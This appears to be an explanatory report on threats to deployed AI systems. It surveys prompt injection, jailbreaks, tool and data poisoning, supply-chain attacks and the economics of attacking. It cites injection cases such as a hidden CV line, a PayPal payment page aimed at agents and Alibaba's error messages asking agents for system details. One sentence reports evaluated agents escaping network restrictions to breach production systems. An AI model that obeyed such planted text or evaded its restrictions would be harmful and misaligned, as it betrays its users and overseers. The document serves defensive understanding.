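# Attacker incentives and the threat landscape for deployed AI systems

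## What attackers can target in a deployed AI system, and who they are

A deployed AI system consists of the model in use, the application people type into, the tools the model can call, the data it reads, the accounts used to access it, and the software and hardware that run it. Attackers can target any of these parts, and the points where they can reach or influence the system make up its attack surface. Similar attacks predate chatbots. Musser, Spring and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) that people have tried for decades to evade automated spam filters and game recommendation algorithms.

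Researchers routinely break today's AI systems. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools) in four different ways within ten days, as Constantin reported in *AI agent security* (2026). But Google's threat researchers, who searched an archive of the public web for text planted to hijack AI systems, reported in April 2026 that they had found mostly pranks, experiments and self-promotion.

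Some attackers do target AI systems in earnest. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, surveys the security of AI agents each year. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition of that survey catalogued plausible threats, while the 2026 edition cites software flaws, vendor warnings and breach reports for nearly every category. So attackers use some of the published weaknesses and leave many others alone, depending on what they can reach and what they want from it.

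### The layers of a company assistant

A company might give its staff an AI assistant that answers questions, reads their email, searches the company's files, sends mail and books meetings. The company pays the model's developer for access and connects the model to its own systems. Much of the vocabulary for attacks on such a system comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute.

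The model is at the centre of the system and consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make the model get it wrong. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces the classic example, in which an image model labels a photograph of a school bus an ostrich because of added noise too faint for a person to notice. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the restrictions on what a model will produce, and the attacker is the user.

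Two more attacks on the model hurt its developer rather than the company that uses it. One is theft of the weights, which lets whoever holds them run a copy of the model. The other is distillation, which requires no break-in. Someone sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. This becomes contentious when the developer's terms forbid it. The closest term in the NIST taxonomy is model extraction, which means querying a model to learn about its architecture and parameters.

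The next layer is the application, which joins its own instructions, the employee's question and the text of any emails into one prompt. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's. The attacker can type this text in as a user (direct injection) or put it in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page (indirect injection), which requires no access to the assistant. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate for interview.

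David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that piece to correct the comparison many security professionals make between prompt injection and SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can now prevent this by passing the user's text to the database in a form that it can never treat as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because they predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. Google, writing about the assistant in its own email and office products, likewise does not regard prompt injection as a problem it can solve once and move on from.

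The damage an injection can do depends on the model's tools and permissions. If the assistant can only summarize, the attacker gets a misleading summary. If it can send mail, David C advises assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the mail tool. The programmer Simon Willison uses "lethal trifecta" to describe an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The company assistant meets all three conditions because it opens the company's files, reads email from strangers and sends replies. Meta's rule of thumb, which Help Net Security describes alongside Willison's trifecta, is that an agent working without human approval should meet at most two of the three.

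The tools an agent uses can themselves be malicious. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and anyone can publish an MCP server. One package, postmark-mcp, went through fifteen clean versions before its publisher added a line of code that sent data out. In tool poisoning, the attacker plants instructions for the model in a tool's description or output. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers a study by the security vendor Ox Security, which analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Among the MCP servers that Ox flagged, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code on installation or import. For agent skills, which are packaged instructions that extend what an agent can do, the figures were 26% and zero. Because these are shares of components already flagged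 by a company that sells protection, they show what bad tools look like but very little about how common they are.

Unlike a planted email, data poisoning changes the model's weights, because the attacker gets altered examples into the training data. A poisoned model may behave normally until a particular word or phrase appears, and then do what the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this is possible because developers collect training data from a huge range of websites, and some datasets are only lists of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what they serve.

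User accounts are a much more familiar target. Employees log in with passwords, and the company's programs connect to the model with a key that the developer uses to identify whom to bill. With stolen credentials, an attacker can see whatever the employee's assistant can access, or run the model at the company's expense. The second use is called LLMjacking, a term that also covers running models on servers their owners left exposed, and none of these attacks requires a flaw in the model.

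Companies that run a model on their own machines need serving software, which loads the weights and answers requests. Server exploitation means taking control of one of these machines through a software flaw or a careless configuration. The surrounding libraries have similar flaws. Smith and Ingram cite one from 2023 in LangChain, a framework for connecting models to data and tools, that would let an attacker run arbitrary code.

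Nearly all of this software builds on open-source packages. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker compromises a package, plug-in or supplier to reach everyone who relies on it. In late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a standard library for building models. The package collected usernames, system files and the contents of home directories. Model files can carry malware too. Researchers found more than 100 malicious models in early 2024 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and were still finding them a year later. In March 2026 a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models, was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available.

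Hardware is the bottom layer. A side-channel attack infers secrets from a chip's timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions, and a hardware Trojan is a malicious change to the chip. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments that recovered simple neural networks from electromagnetic signals. Copying a large commercial model in someone else's data centre would be much harder.

Smith and Ingram, who work at Sandia National Laboratories, argue that conventional intrusions into an AI system are often more practical than the mathematically constructed attacks that fill the academic literature, provided the attacker already has access to the computers. Getting that access, however, is much of the work. Indirect prompt injection fits neither category because it requires no mathematics and no access to the computers, only the ability to put text where a model will read it.

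### Who attacks, and what they want

Participants in the July 2022 workshop behind the 2023 report by Musser and colleagues expected attacks to cluster where defeating a model would earn private hackers money or give a state a strategic advantage. This was a forecast, since most attacks known at the time had happened in research settings. It still describes two of the main groups of attackers.

Criminals want money, which they can get by stealing data, reselling access to models, or making an agent pay them. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that the security company Forcepoint found a web page containing a complete PayPal transaction, with instructions for any AI agent able to make payments. States want secrets and strategic advantage. They can use an assistant to get into a company's mail, and the developer's weights and research may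 be more valuable to them than anything a customer holds.

Competitors want to save the cost of research, so they have reason to distill the model or steal trade secrets. They can be hard to distinguish from state attackers when a government wants its own companies to catch up.

Hobbyists act from curiosity or for status. One prank found in the web scans is an instruction for any AI system reading the page to tweet like a bird. Website owners have business reasons. Some want AI assistants to recommend their firm over others, and some want AI systems to stay off their pages. Adding a line of hidden text takes a site owner almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if it rarely works. That may be part of why such text makes up so much of what the scans find.

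Security researchers break more systems than most of these people, but they normally report what they find instead of using it.

Attackers don't always fit neatly into these categories. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud provider, admitted that its command-line tool had returned error messages containing instructions for AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the messages asked for the computer's login name and public IP address, and for the agent's task and operating instructions. The company called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop. There is no sign that any agent handed over the data, but the technique was indirect prompt injection, and it came from a supplier that the customer was paying. A defender who sees only the injected text can't tell whether its author is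 a thief, a prankster or a vendor's anti-abuse team.

### What counts as an attack on an AI system

News coverage and industry reports often group together three different kinds of event. In an attack on an AI system, someone steals the system's data, hijacks its tools, copies its model or uses up its computing power. In an attack that uses AI as a tool, the target can be anything. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails to bank customers has attacked the customers, and the chatbot worked as built. When an AI agent acts without authorization, there may be no human attacker. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their network restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*.

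The same roundup lists that breach beside two waves of self-spreading malware that hit software developers in May and June 2026. People wrote that malware, which exploited the configuration files of AI coding assistants, among other things, so it was at least partly an attack on AI systems. Counting the entries in such a list as "AI incidents" would not show what attackers choose to attack.

Some cases belong under two headings. If a criminal jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with malware, the jailbreak is an attack on the AI system, and whatever the criminal then does with the malware is a use of AI as a tool.

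### From weakness to harm

A weakness must pass through several stages before it harms anyone, and a different kind of evidence can reveal it at each stage.

| Stage | What has happened | Evidence that can show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakness | Something about the system would let a person break its rules | Laboratory experiments |
| Published vulnerability | Someone has described a specific flaw, often with an entry in the public CVE catalogue | Catalogues and vendor advisories |
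| Exploit | A method exists that turns the flaw into an effect | Research papers, published code |
| Attempted use | Someone has aimed the method at a real target | Web scans, decoy systems, product logs |
| Success | The target did what the attacker wanted | Product logs, incident investigations |
| Harm | Someone has lost money, data or service | Case reports, court records, surveys |

These stages can come in a different order, and most weaknesses don't go through all of them. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, led to an exploit and a published vulnerability but no known attempt by an attacker. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs built a working demonstration in which a single email could make Copilot, an assistant much like the one described above, leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Aim Labs told Microsoft privately, and Microsoft fixed the flaw on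 its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The method no longer worked when the CVE entry appeared on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that attackers had ever used it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls this the first real-world exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a real product, not that an attacker used it.

A count of published vulnerabilities is a poor measure of how many weaknesses exist, because many are never catalogued. The CVE for EchoLeak covers one route through one product, but the underlying weakness, that a model cannot separate instructions from data, has no patch. Musser and colleagues add that people often disagree about what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system. Sunglasses can defeat a facial recognition system, for example, but it is hard to call wearing them an attack. They also expected companies to be more likely to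 leave systems with known vulnerabilities online when a full repair is impossible.

The later stages are harder to see from outside. A hidden instruction on a web page is proof of an attempt, but it doesn't show whether any assistant read or obeyed it. The company running the assistant might know from its logs. Similarly, the nearly 47,000 LiteLLM downloads don't show how many companies ran the malicious code or lost anything to it, because a downloaded package isn't necessarily run and automated systems can download the same package many times.

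## Economic models of when an attack pays

Someone who attacks computers for money will keep doing it only if the attacks earn more than they cost. For an attack on many targets, the expected profit is

profit = N × p × v − F − N × c − K

N is the number of targets the attack reaches, p is the chance that it works on each one, and v is the money the attacker makes from each success. F is the fixed cost of building the attack, which doesn't depend on N, and c is the additional cost per target. K is the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the attacker's loss if caught. A laboratory demonstration shows that p is above zero but leaves the other five terms unknown.

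Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks security people have neglected the economics of attacks. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* starts from the textbook picture of one defender facing one attacker, who tries every method until something works, so the defender has to block them all. That picture can't hold for all of the two billion people then online, because there were far fewer attackers than users. Even if there had been two million attackers, there would have been a thousand users for each. If attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack every target continuously, and spam would swamp all other internet traffic. Herley concludes that cost is the main limit on what attackers do.

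A product's market share affects N, which is why people have long used it to predict what criminals will attack next.

### Mac malware and the 16.7% threshold

For most of the 2000s, Macs had very little malware, and people disagreed about whether Apple's software was safer or Macs were just too rare to be worth attacking. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to estimate how common Macs would have to become before criminals targeted them. Andy Greenberg set out the short argument in a 2012 Forbes article that MacSurfer reproduces.

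Let f be the share of computers that run the majority platform, Windows, so that Macs make up 1 − f. Suppose antivirus software on Windows stops a fraction d of attacks, Macs have no antivirus software, and every infected computer is worth the same amount v. Malware for Windows then earns (1 − d)fv and malware for Macs earns (1 − f)v. Criminals are indifferent between the two when

(1 − d)f = 1 − f

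since v cancels. Solving for f gives 1/(2 − d), so the minority platform becomes the better target once its share passes (1 − d)/(2 − d). O'Donnell assumed that antivirus software caught 80% of new malware. With d = 0.8 the threshold is 0.2/1.2, or 16.7%. Better protection on Windows lowers it, because criminals then earn less from Windows.

In April 2012, the Flashback malware infected around 700,000 Macs. Macs had about an 11% share at the time, according to ;login:'s *Musings* (2012), so the outbreak came earlier than O'Donnell had calculated. The model gives an 11% threshold only if d was about 0.88.

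O'Donnell attributed this to antivirus programs improving more than he expected. In a test that March, the weakest program detected 93.1% of 300,000 malware samples and the strongest 99.7%. But when Greenberg put 93% into the equation, the threshold fell to 6.5%, which Apple had passed years before. So with the measured detection rates, the model predicts the outbreak too early instead of too late. The test may also overstate how well the programs worked in practice, since criminals keep releasing variants that no test collection contains yet.

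Apple's share is uncertain too. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* put it at roughly 7% worldwide and above 10% in the United States. TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) cited counts of visits to popular websites that put it between 11.7% and 17.6% in the US, Canada and several European countries. At 7% the model fits the outbreak if d was 0.92, and at 17.6% it fits if d was 0.79. Because both inputs are so uncertain, the model could fit almost any outbreak date, so Flashback is a weak test of it.

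The model's assumptions about antivirus software are a bigger problem. If antivirus software worked equally well on Macs and Windows, the detection rates would cancel out, and criminals would prefer Macs only once Macs had more than 50% of the market. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) gives an example in which Windows has 85% of the market, Macs have 4%, and Macs stop 80% of attacks. Windows would have to stop 99% before criminals preferred Macs.

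O'Donnell acknowledged that computers also differ in value, and that a system controlling Iranian centrifuges is worth far more to an attacker than a grandmother's PC. AI systems differ in the same way. An assistant that can make payments is worth more to a thief than one that only summarizes documents, but market share does not measure that difference.

The model also leaves out the effort and expense of switching platforms. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that writing malware for a new operating system means learning new skills, acquiring new software and even picking up new slang. Antti Tikkanen of the antivirus company F-Secure added that there was no real market for Mac malware, so attackers had to build their own tools. On Windows, some criminals wrote exploits, others packaged them into kits, and others rented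 the kits out. According to SecurityWeek's *Don't Panic Over Latest Mac Malware Story*, that supply chain took twenty years to develop. These obstacles may be why mass Mac malware didn't arrive when Apple passed 6.5%.

Market share also doesn't predict how malware will get onto a machine. F-Secure attributed another burst of Mac malware to criminals who had manipulated Google's image search results, and expected it to end once Google fixed the problem. Flashback used a Java flaw that Apple left unpatched for 48 days after Oracle, Java's owner, released a fix. Openings like these raise the chance of success or cut the cost of building an attack, whatever the platform's share.

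In Arce's version of the model, market share and security determine each other. Users prefer popular platforms with little malware, while attackers prefer popular platforms with weak security. In equilibrium, the ratio of two platforms' market shares equals the square root of the inverse ratio of their vulnerabilities, so a platform that lets through a quarter as many attacks as its rival has twice the rival's share. Better security therefore attracts more users, and the larger user base attracts more attackers.

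The result fits Arce's own figures poorly. He puts Windows at about 91% of the PC market and Macs at 7.5%, a ratio of about 12 to 1. For his formula to produce that ratio, Macs would have to be nearly 150 times as vulnerable as Windows, but Tikkanen saw no big difference between the two systems. People also choose computers for their price, their software and what they use at work, and these factors can outweigh the effect of malware.

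### Adding the cost of building the attack

A small example shows how much the fixed cost matters. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a market has 10 million users, each successful attack earns $2, and the attack costs $100,000 to build. Ignore the cost per target and the expected penalty. If a product has market share s, an attack on all its users breaks even when

10,000,000 × s × p × $2 = $100,000

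which means that s × p must equal 0.005.

| Chance of success per user | Income if every user had the product | Share above which the attack pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $20,000 | Never |
| 1% | $200,000 | 50% |
| 5% | $1,000,000 | 10% |

The break-even market share rises from 10% to 50% when the success rate falls from 5% to 1%, and at 0.1% attacking even a monopoly would not pay. The break-even share also depends on the size of the market, because the attacker needs a certain number of victims regardless of market size. With 100 million users instead of 10 million, an attack that works 1% of the time would pay above a share of 5%. So there is no general threshold, whether O'Donnell's 16.7% or the 50% that IBM has proposed for AI technologies.

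The cost per target can matter even more. At a 1% success rate, each user is worth two cents to the attacker on average. If attacking each user costs three cents, the attacker loses an average of one cent per user, and a bigger market increases the total loss. Predicting crime from laboratory success rates therefore also requires knowing what each attempt costs.

### Scalable and targeted attacks

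Herley classifies financially motivated attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. In a scalable attack, such as mass phishing or a self-spreading worm, doubling the number of targets adds very little to the total cost. In a non-scalable attack, each target takes some work, so the cost rises in proportion to the number of targets. An email written for one particular finance director is non-scalable, but it is much more likely to succeed than one addressed to "Dear Paypal customer".

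Herley argues that most types of attack don't scale, because they require effort for each victim. The few types that do scale account for many of the attacks people see. When an attack reaches millions of people, defenders notice it, and other criminals learn what works and begin to compete.

A non-scalable attacker has to choose targets well, which is hard. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to make a profit. The attacker must find a visible feature that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. For comparison, Herley cites figures showing that a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. Reaching that ratio took decades of work and millions of examples. A criminal starting on a new kind of victim has no examples, and can get them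 only by attacking people at a loss.

Wealth makes some targets easy to pick out. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that an attacker who puts effort into each victim needs victims of well above average value, and needs that value to be visible. Fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth, because a small number of very rich people pull the average up. A targeted attacker who is after money should therefore ignore nearly everyone. On this account most careless users escape harm because attacking them individually isn't worth the trouble.

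Attackers also have to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with stolen bank passwords needs "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a way the bank can't reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Herley thinks the supply of mules limits this business far more than the supply of passwords does. In 2010 the owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam apparently earned $2.7 million from it. Criminals who sold access to infected machines in developed countries got roughly $100 to $180 per thousand machines.

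Indirect prompt injection can be either scalable or targeted in Herley's sense. A web page with hidden instructions costs the same to publish whether ten AI agents read it or ten million, so the attack scales. The attacker doesn't need to find the agents that can make payments, as long as enough of the agents that read the page can and will. An email written to extract a particular file from one company's assistant takes research into that company, so it makes sense only if the file is valuable. Injections like this should therefore be rare and aimed at rich targets.

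### Why attackers keep using old exploits

Fixed costs also affect how often attackers change their methods. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) model an attacker who already has a working exploit. Income from the exploit falls as owners patch their machines. The attacker can pay to develop another at any point, but has little reason to while the old one still brings in enough. A second exploit for the same version of the same program is particularly poor value, since it mostly reaches machines that the first can already reach.

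By this reasoning, mass attackers should use only one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new exploits. Under ordinary assumptions about how much people discount future income, the estimated wait before a new exploit is worth its cost is at least 100 to 400 days. The model covers mass attackers as a group. They mostly take their tools from a shared pool and seldom write their own, so they tend to switch tools at similar times.

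Allodi and colleagues checked this against records from the security company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years each. They compared pairs of attacks on similar machines to see whether the second attack used the same flaw as the first. This was the most common case for every kind of software. A second attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days. For browser plug-ins, attacks on a different flaw in a different version were the next most common, and attacks on a different flaw in the same version were the rarest, as the model predicts. The results for server software were mixed.

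The researchers could not observe when criminals adopted a new exploit, so they used the gap between attacks as a proxy. Symantec's products record only the attacks they recognize, which probably makes old exploits look more dominant than they are. The data set dates from 2013, well before today's AI systems.

The model is still useful for AI systems if one considers who installs the patch. Attackers could use old exploits for years because millions of owners were slow to update. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak, by contrast, reached every customer at once. Attackers who expect such a response have less time to recover the cost of an exploit for a hosted assistant. A company that runs its own model-serving software has to install patches itself, and if it is slow to do so, attackers can still use old exploits against it.

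The cost of developing the attack may also differ. As that cost approaches zero, the model's attacker stops being reluctant and, like the textbook attacker, can adopt a new method at any time. A jailbreak copied from a forum and pasted into a chat window is close to that limit, while an exploit for the underlying software usually costs much more to develop.

### When everyone runs the same software

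A larger market share raises the return on attacking a product only if the same exploit works on all the machines that run it. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) raised this concern about Windows, comparing its dominance to a farm that grows a single crop. Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the US by one estimate at the time, and its market share was above 97% by another. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda could spread from computer to computer because the next one was very likely to run the same software.

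Spare machines don't help against this kind of failure if they have the same flaw. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted governments to push for a mix of operating systems, so that one attack could not bring down everything. The trade association that published their report had campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust cases, though it said the seven security experts had reached their conclusions independently. The general argument depends on the flaw being the same everywhere, not on Microsoft being at fault. Software makers can make the flaw differ between machines without giving up any market share. Modern operating systems, for example, load programs at unpredictable places in memory, so an exploit that relies on a fixed location fails on most machines. Herley describes this as turning a scalable attack into a non-scalable one.

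For an AI system, the relevant market share is that of the component the exploit works on. A company might switch from one developer's model to another's but connect to it through the same package, and so stay exposed to an attack like the one on LiteLLM. Conversely, a thousand companies may use the same model with different instructions, tools and permissions, so that text that hijacks one assistant is useless against another. Market-share figures for chatbots don't reflect either situation.

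### Language models and small targets

All of these models imply that obscurity offers some protection. If a skilled person needs weeks to find a flaw and build an exploit, a program with a few hundred users isn't worth the time. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that large language models will erode this protection. The paper uses a simpler formula, in which profit equals the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. It points out that an application with 10,000 users may be cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Criminals therefore go after popular software and use the same crude attack on every victim, such as encrypting all their files and demanding a ransom.

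One argument is that AI models can cheaply do work that used to require a person's attention. That would lower the fixed cost of attacking obscure software. It would also lower the cost of tailoring an attack to each victim, so criminals would no longer have to choose between reaching many people and exploiting each one thoroughly.

To test the first part, the researchers collected 200 Chrome extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for security flaws in their code. The model flagged 54, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, of which three were serious. One extension took its settings from a web domain whose registration had lapsed, so a stranger could have registered the domain and sent malicious settings to every user. The researchers reported the flaws to the developers, but only one replied and fixed the problem.

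The whole search cost $270 in model fees, or $90 for each serious flaw. If an attack on an extension with 1,000 users worked on 1% of them, the attacker would have to make $9 from each of the ten victims to cover the $90. Checking the reports, writing the exploit and collecting the money would cost extra. Carlini and colleagues judged the attack very unlikely to be profitable yet.

The second part used half a million emails from employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, as a stand-in for what a thief might find on a victim's computer. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords, and a little over 30% of what it flagged was wrong. Language models found over 600, with an error rate below 5%. The conventional scan cost $1.50, while the cheapest models cost $60 to $100. At these prices, a language model is the better choice if a stolen password is worth more than 40 cents,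 assuming that someone removes the false hits for free.

A language model can also find information that password scanners don't look for, such as material for blackmail. When researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to, it correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague. Running this search over all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars. In another test, a model searched a million images from the web at about one cent each and found 12 that contained real financial information, a cost of more than $800 per useful image.

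Tailoring an attack to different computer systems was cheaper. The researchers set up five web servers running different software and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet control of each. On all five, it found the login code and added lines to steal passwords, and it successfully restarted four. In another test, a model navigated a bank's payment pages to send $500 to an address the researchers chose, for about $3 in fees. The real bank asks for a second confirmation before paying a new recipient, which an actual thief would also have to get past.

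The argument is weakest on how attackers collect the money, as the bank's confirmation step shows. The experiments show that models can find flaws and sensitive information, but no one in them was paid. A blackmailer still has to persuade the victim to pay and then keep the money without getting caught, and Herley's account of bank fraud suggests that this can be the hardest part. Cheaper searching helps a criminal only until another step becomes the bottleneck.

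The cost figures, however, go out of date quickly. They come from models available in early 2025, and by then GPT-4o mini was finding passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of the price. An attack that loses money when each flaw costs $90 could become profitable if that cost fell to $1.

This matters for deployed AI systems because many of them are small targets. A company that connects a model to its own files and tools has built a unique system, which until now an attacker would have had to study by hand. If a model can do that work for a few dollars, being unique no longer protects the system much. The company could run the same search on its own system first, but the one reply the researchers got from the extension developers suggests that many owners of small software won't.

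### Attackers who don't need a profit

Carlini and colleagues explicitly limit their analysis to criminals who want money. A state that wants to steal a rival's secrets or disable its infrastructure doesn't have to recover its costs from the victims, so it can spend far more than $100,000 on an exploit it will use once. Market share is a poor predictor of what such an attacker will target, because it may care about a single system that nobody else uses. Non-financial attackers also skip the step that Herley considers so difficult, since a spy is finished once the file is copied and doesn't need a money mule.

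Curiosity and status can reverse the prediction that attackers prefer systems with a larger market share. Curiosity motivated the Morris worm of 1988, one of the first to spread across the internet. In 1996 hackers changed the US Justice Department's website to read "Department of Injustice". Researchers broke into Macs at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2009, 2010 and 2011, while criminals were ignoring them. TUAW explained that Apple's reputation for security made a successful attack more impressive. A new AI model that its developer describes as exceptionally safe may attract attackers for the same reason, even if it has few customers.

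Allodi and colleagues let revenue include "kudos on hacker forums", which treats admiration as another kind of income. But nobody knows how much kudos makes up for a week's work. Without an independent measure, one can use the model to explain any attack after the fact by assuming that the attacker enjoyed it enough.

The formula can mislead even about criminals who do want money, because it assumes each attacker decides alone and pays the full cost of development. In practice, attackers watch and imitate each other. Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* quotes O'Donnell as saying of the first Mac attacks that people were "testing the waters", and adds that ready-made crime kits had let criminals scale up quickly in the past. The first attacker may be a hobbyist, or a criminal who has misjudged the odds, and later attackers can buy or copy the result. In the invented example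 above, an attack that worked on 1% of users paid only if the product had more than half the market. If an attacker can rent a tool someone else has built for $5,000, the same attack pays at a market share of 2.5%.

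## Market share and the timing of attacks

In February 2024, IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2024*, the annual report of the company's security arm, predicted that criminals would invest in tools for attacking AI once a single technology approached 50% of the market, or once the market narrowed to three or fewer technologies. IBM called this point attack-surface maturity, when a technology is common and uniform enough that criminals can build a tool once and reuse it on many targets.

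IBM argued that attacking a technology takes too much time and money to give a good return unless most organizations in the world use it. In early 2024, the company thought AI was far from that point because too many generative AI tools were spread across too many companies (Security Intelligence, 2024, IBM's security blog). But because attacking a technology has a fixed cost, the market share needed to break even depends on the size of the market.

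As a sign of criminals' interest, IBM also cited the more than 800,000 posts mentioning AI or GPT that X-Force counted on criminal forums and markets in 2023. But the products it describes from those forums, WormGPT and FraudGPT, were chatbots sold to criminals for tasks such as writing phishing emails. Their buyers want to use AI rather than attack it, so the posts are weak evidence for this forecast. IBM also sells security services, so it could benefit if companies followed its advice to secure their AI before the attacks came. Still, the forecast is more useful than most vendors' warnings because it includes a threshold that others can check.

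### The three precedents

IBM based the threshold on three earlier kinds of crime: ransomware, business email fraud and illicit cryptocurrency mining. It argued that in each case criminals scaled up after one product or a few suppliers came to dominate a market.

The ransomware case starts with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on a company's network. An intruder who controls it can reach most of the company's machines. Microsoft released Active Directory in 2000 with a new version of Windows for servers. The company had 49% of the server market a year later and overtook Unix in 2006. Between 2009 and 2011, state-linked hackers exploited Active Directory in attacks on oil companies and the security firm RSA. In 2011 the French researcher Benjamin Delpy released Mimikatz, a program that extracts login credentials from Windows machines, and both states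 and criminals quickly adopted it. In 2014 criminals used these methods to reach shops' payment terminals, and some of the same groups later moved on to ransomware.

The sequence fits IBM's account, but the delays are long. Microsoft had a 49% market share eight years before the first of these state attacks and 13 years before the criminal wave of 2014. Even counting from 2006, the wave came eight years later. A market-share threshold reached about a decade before the criminal attacks doesn't help much in deciding when to prepare.

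In business email fraud, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and persuades an employee to pay a false invoice. IBM says that losses climbed sharply once Microsoft's Office 365, now called Microsoft 365, neared half the market. It had 48% in 2019, when reported US losses passed $1.7 billion. But IBM also reports that criminals were already targeting Office 365 with phishing and ransomware in 2016, when only 8.5% of Fortune 500 companies used it.

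Losses didn't jump when Office 365's market share was near 50% either. They rose fastest before it reached that level. According to IBM, losses grew by 87.5% in 2017, 77.8% in 2018 and 41.7% in 2019. Given the 2019 total of $1.7 billion, these rates imply losses of about $360 million in 2016, $680 million in 2017 and $1.2 billion in 2018. Percentage growth naturally slows as the total gets bigger, but the dollar increase didn't accelerate in 2019 either, at about $500 million in both 2018 and 2019. Losses then reached $2.7 billion in IBM's figure for 2022, an average increase of about $330 million a year.

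The 48% may not be a share of the email market. IBM's timeline puts 52% of users of Exchange, Microsoft's email server, on companies' own machines and 48% in the cloud. If the 48% in the text is the same figure, it shows Microsoft's existing customers moving to the cloud, not Microsoft overtaking its rivals. That move would still have given criminals a reason to build phishing kits that imitate the cloud login page, and they did build them. The fraud itself works with any email system, and IBM attributes its long success mainly to the spread of email in the 2000s.

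The third precedent is the weakest. Between 2017 and 2018, the number of cloud providers in an annual comparison by the research firm Gartner fell from 14 to six, and the top three controlled roughly 60% of the market. The security company Symantec reported an 8,500% increase in malware that mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Yet IBM says this malware largely targeted home network devices and users' own computers, which cloud consolidation would not have made easier to attack. IBM also concedes that cryptocurrency prices were at record levels and that newer currencies could be mined on ordinary processors. Either change would have made mining more profitable without any consolidation. Criminals later wrote mining malware specifically for Amazon's cloud, so concentration may have influenced their later choice of targets.

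The way IBM chose its three cases is a problem for all of them. IBM started with the types of attack that had dominated its recent reports, then looked back for a market that had consolidated beforehand. That method can't find a dominant technology that criminals ignored, and it will tend to miss technologies they attacked at a small market share, such as Macs at the time of Flashback. A fairer test would be to list all the business technologies that passed 50% market share in some period, count how many attracted new criminal tools within five years, and do the same for technologies that never came close.

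### AI's market share since 2023

By one estimate, AI met IBM's first condition before IBM published it. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that OpenAI accounted for 50% of companies' use of language models at the end of 2023. That share fell to 34% in late 2024, according to an earlier Menlo report quoted by Willison (2024), and to 25% by mid-2025, behind Anthropic at 32%. Menlo's next report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%.

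By contrast, *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, from another venture capital firm, a16z, gives OpenAI about 56% of spending, based on a survey that covers much of the same year.

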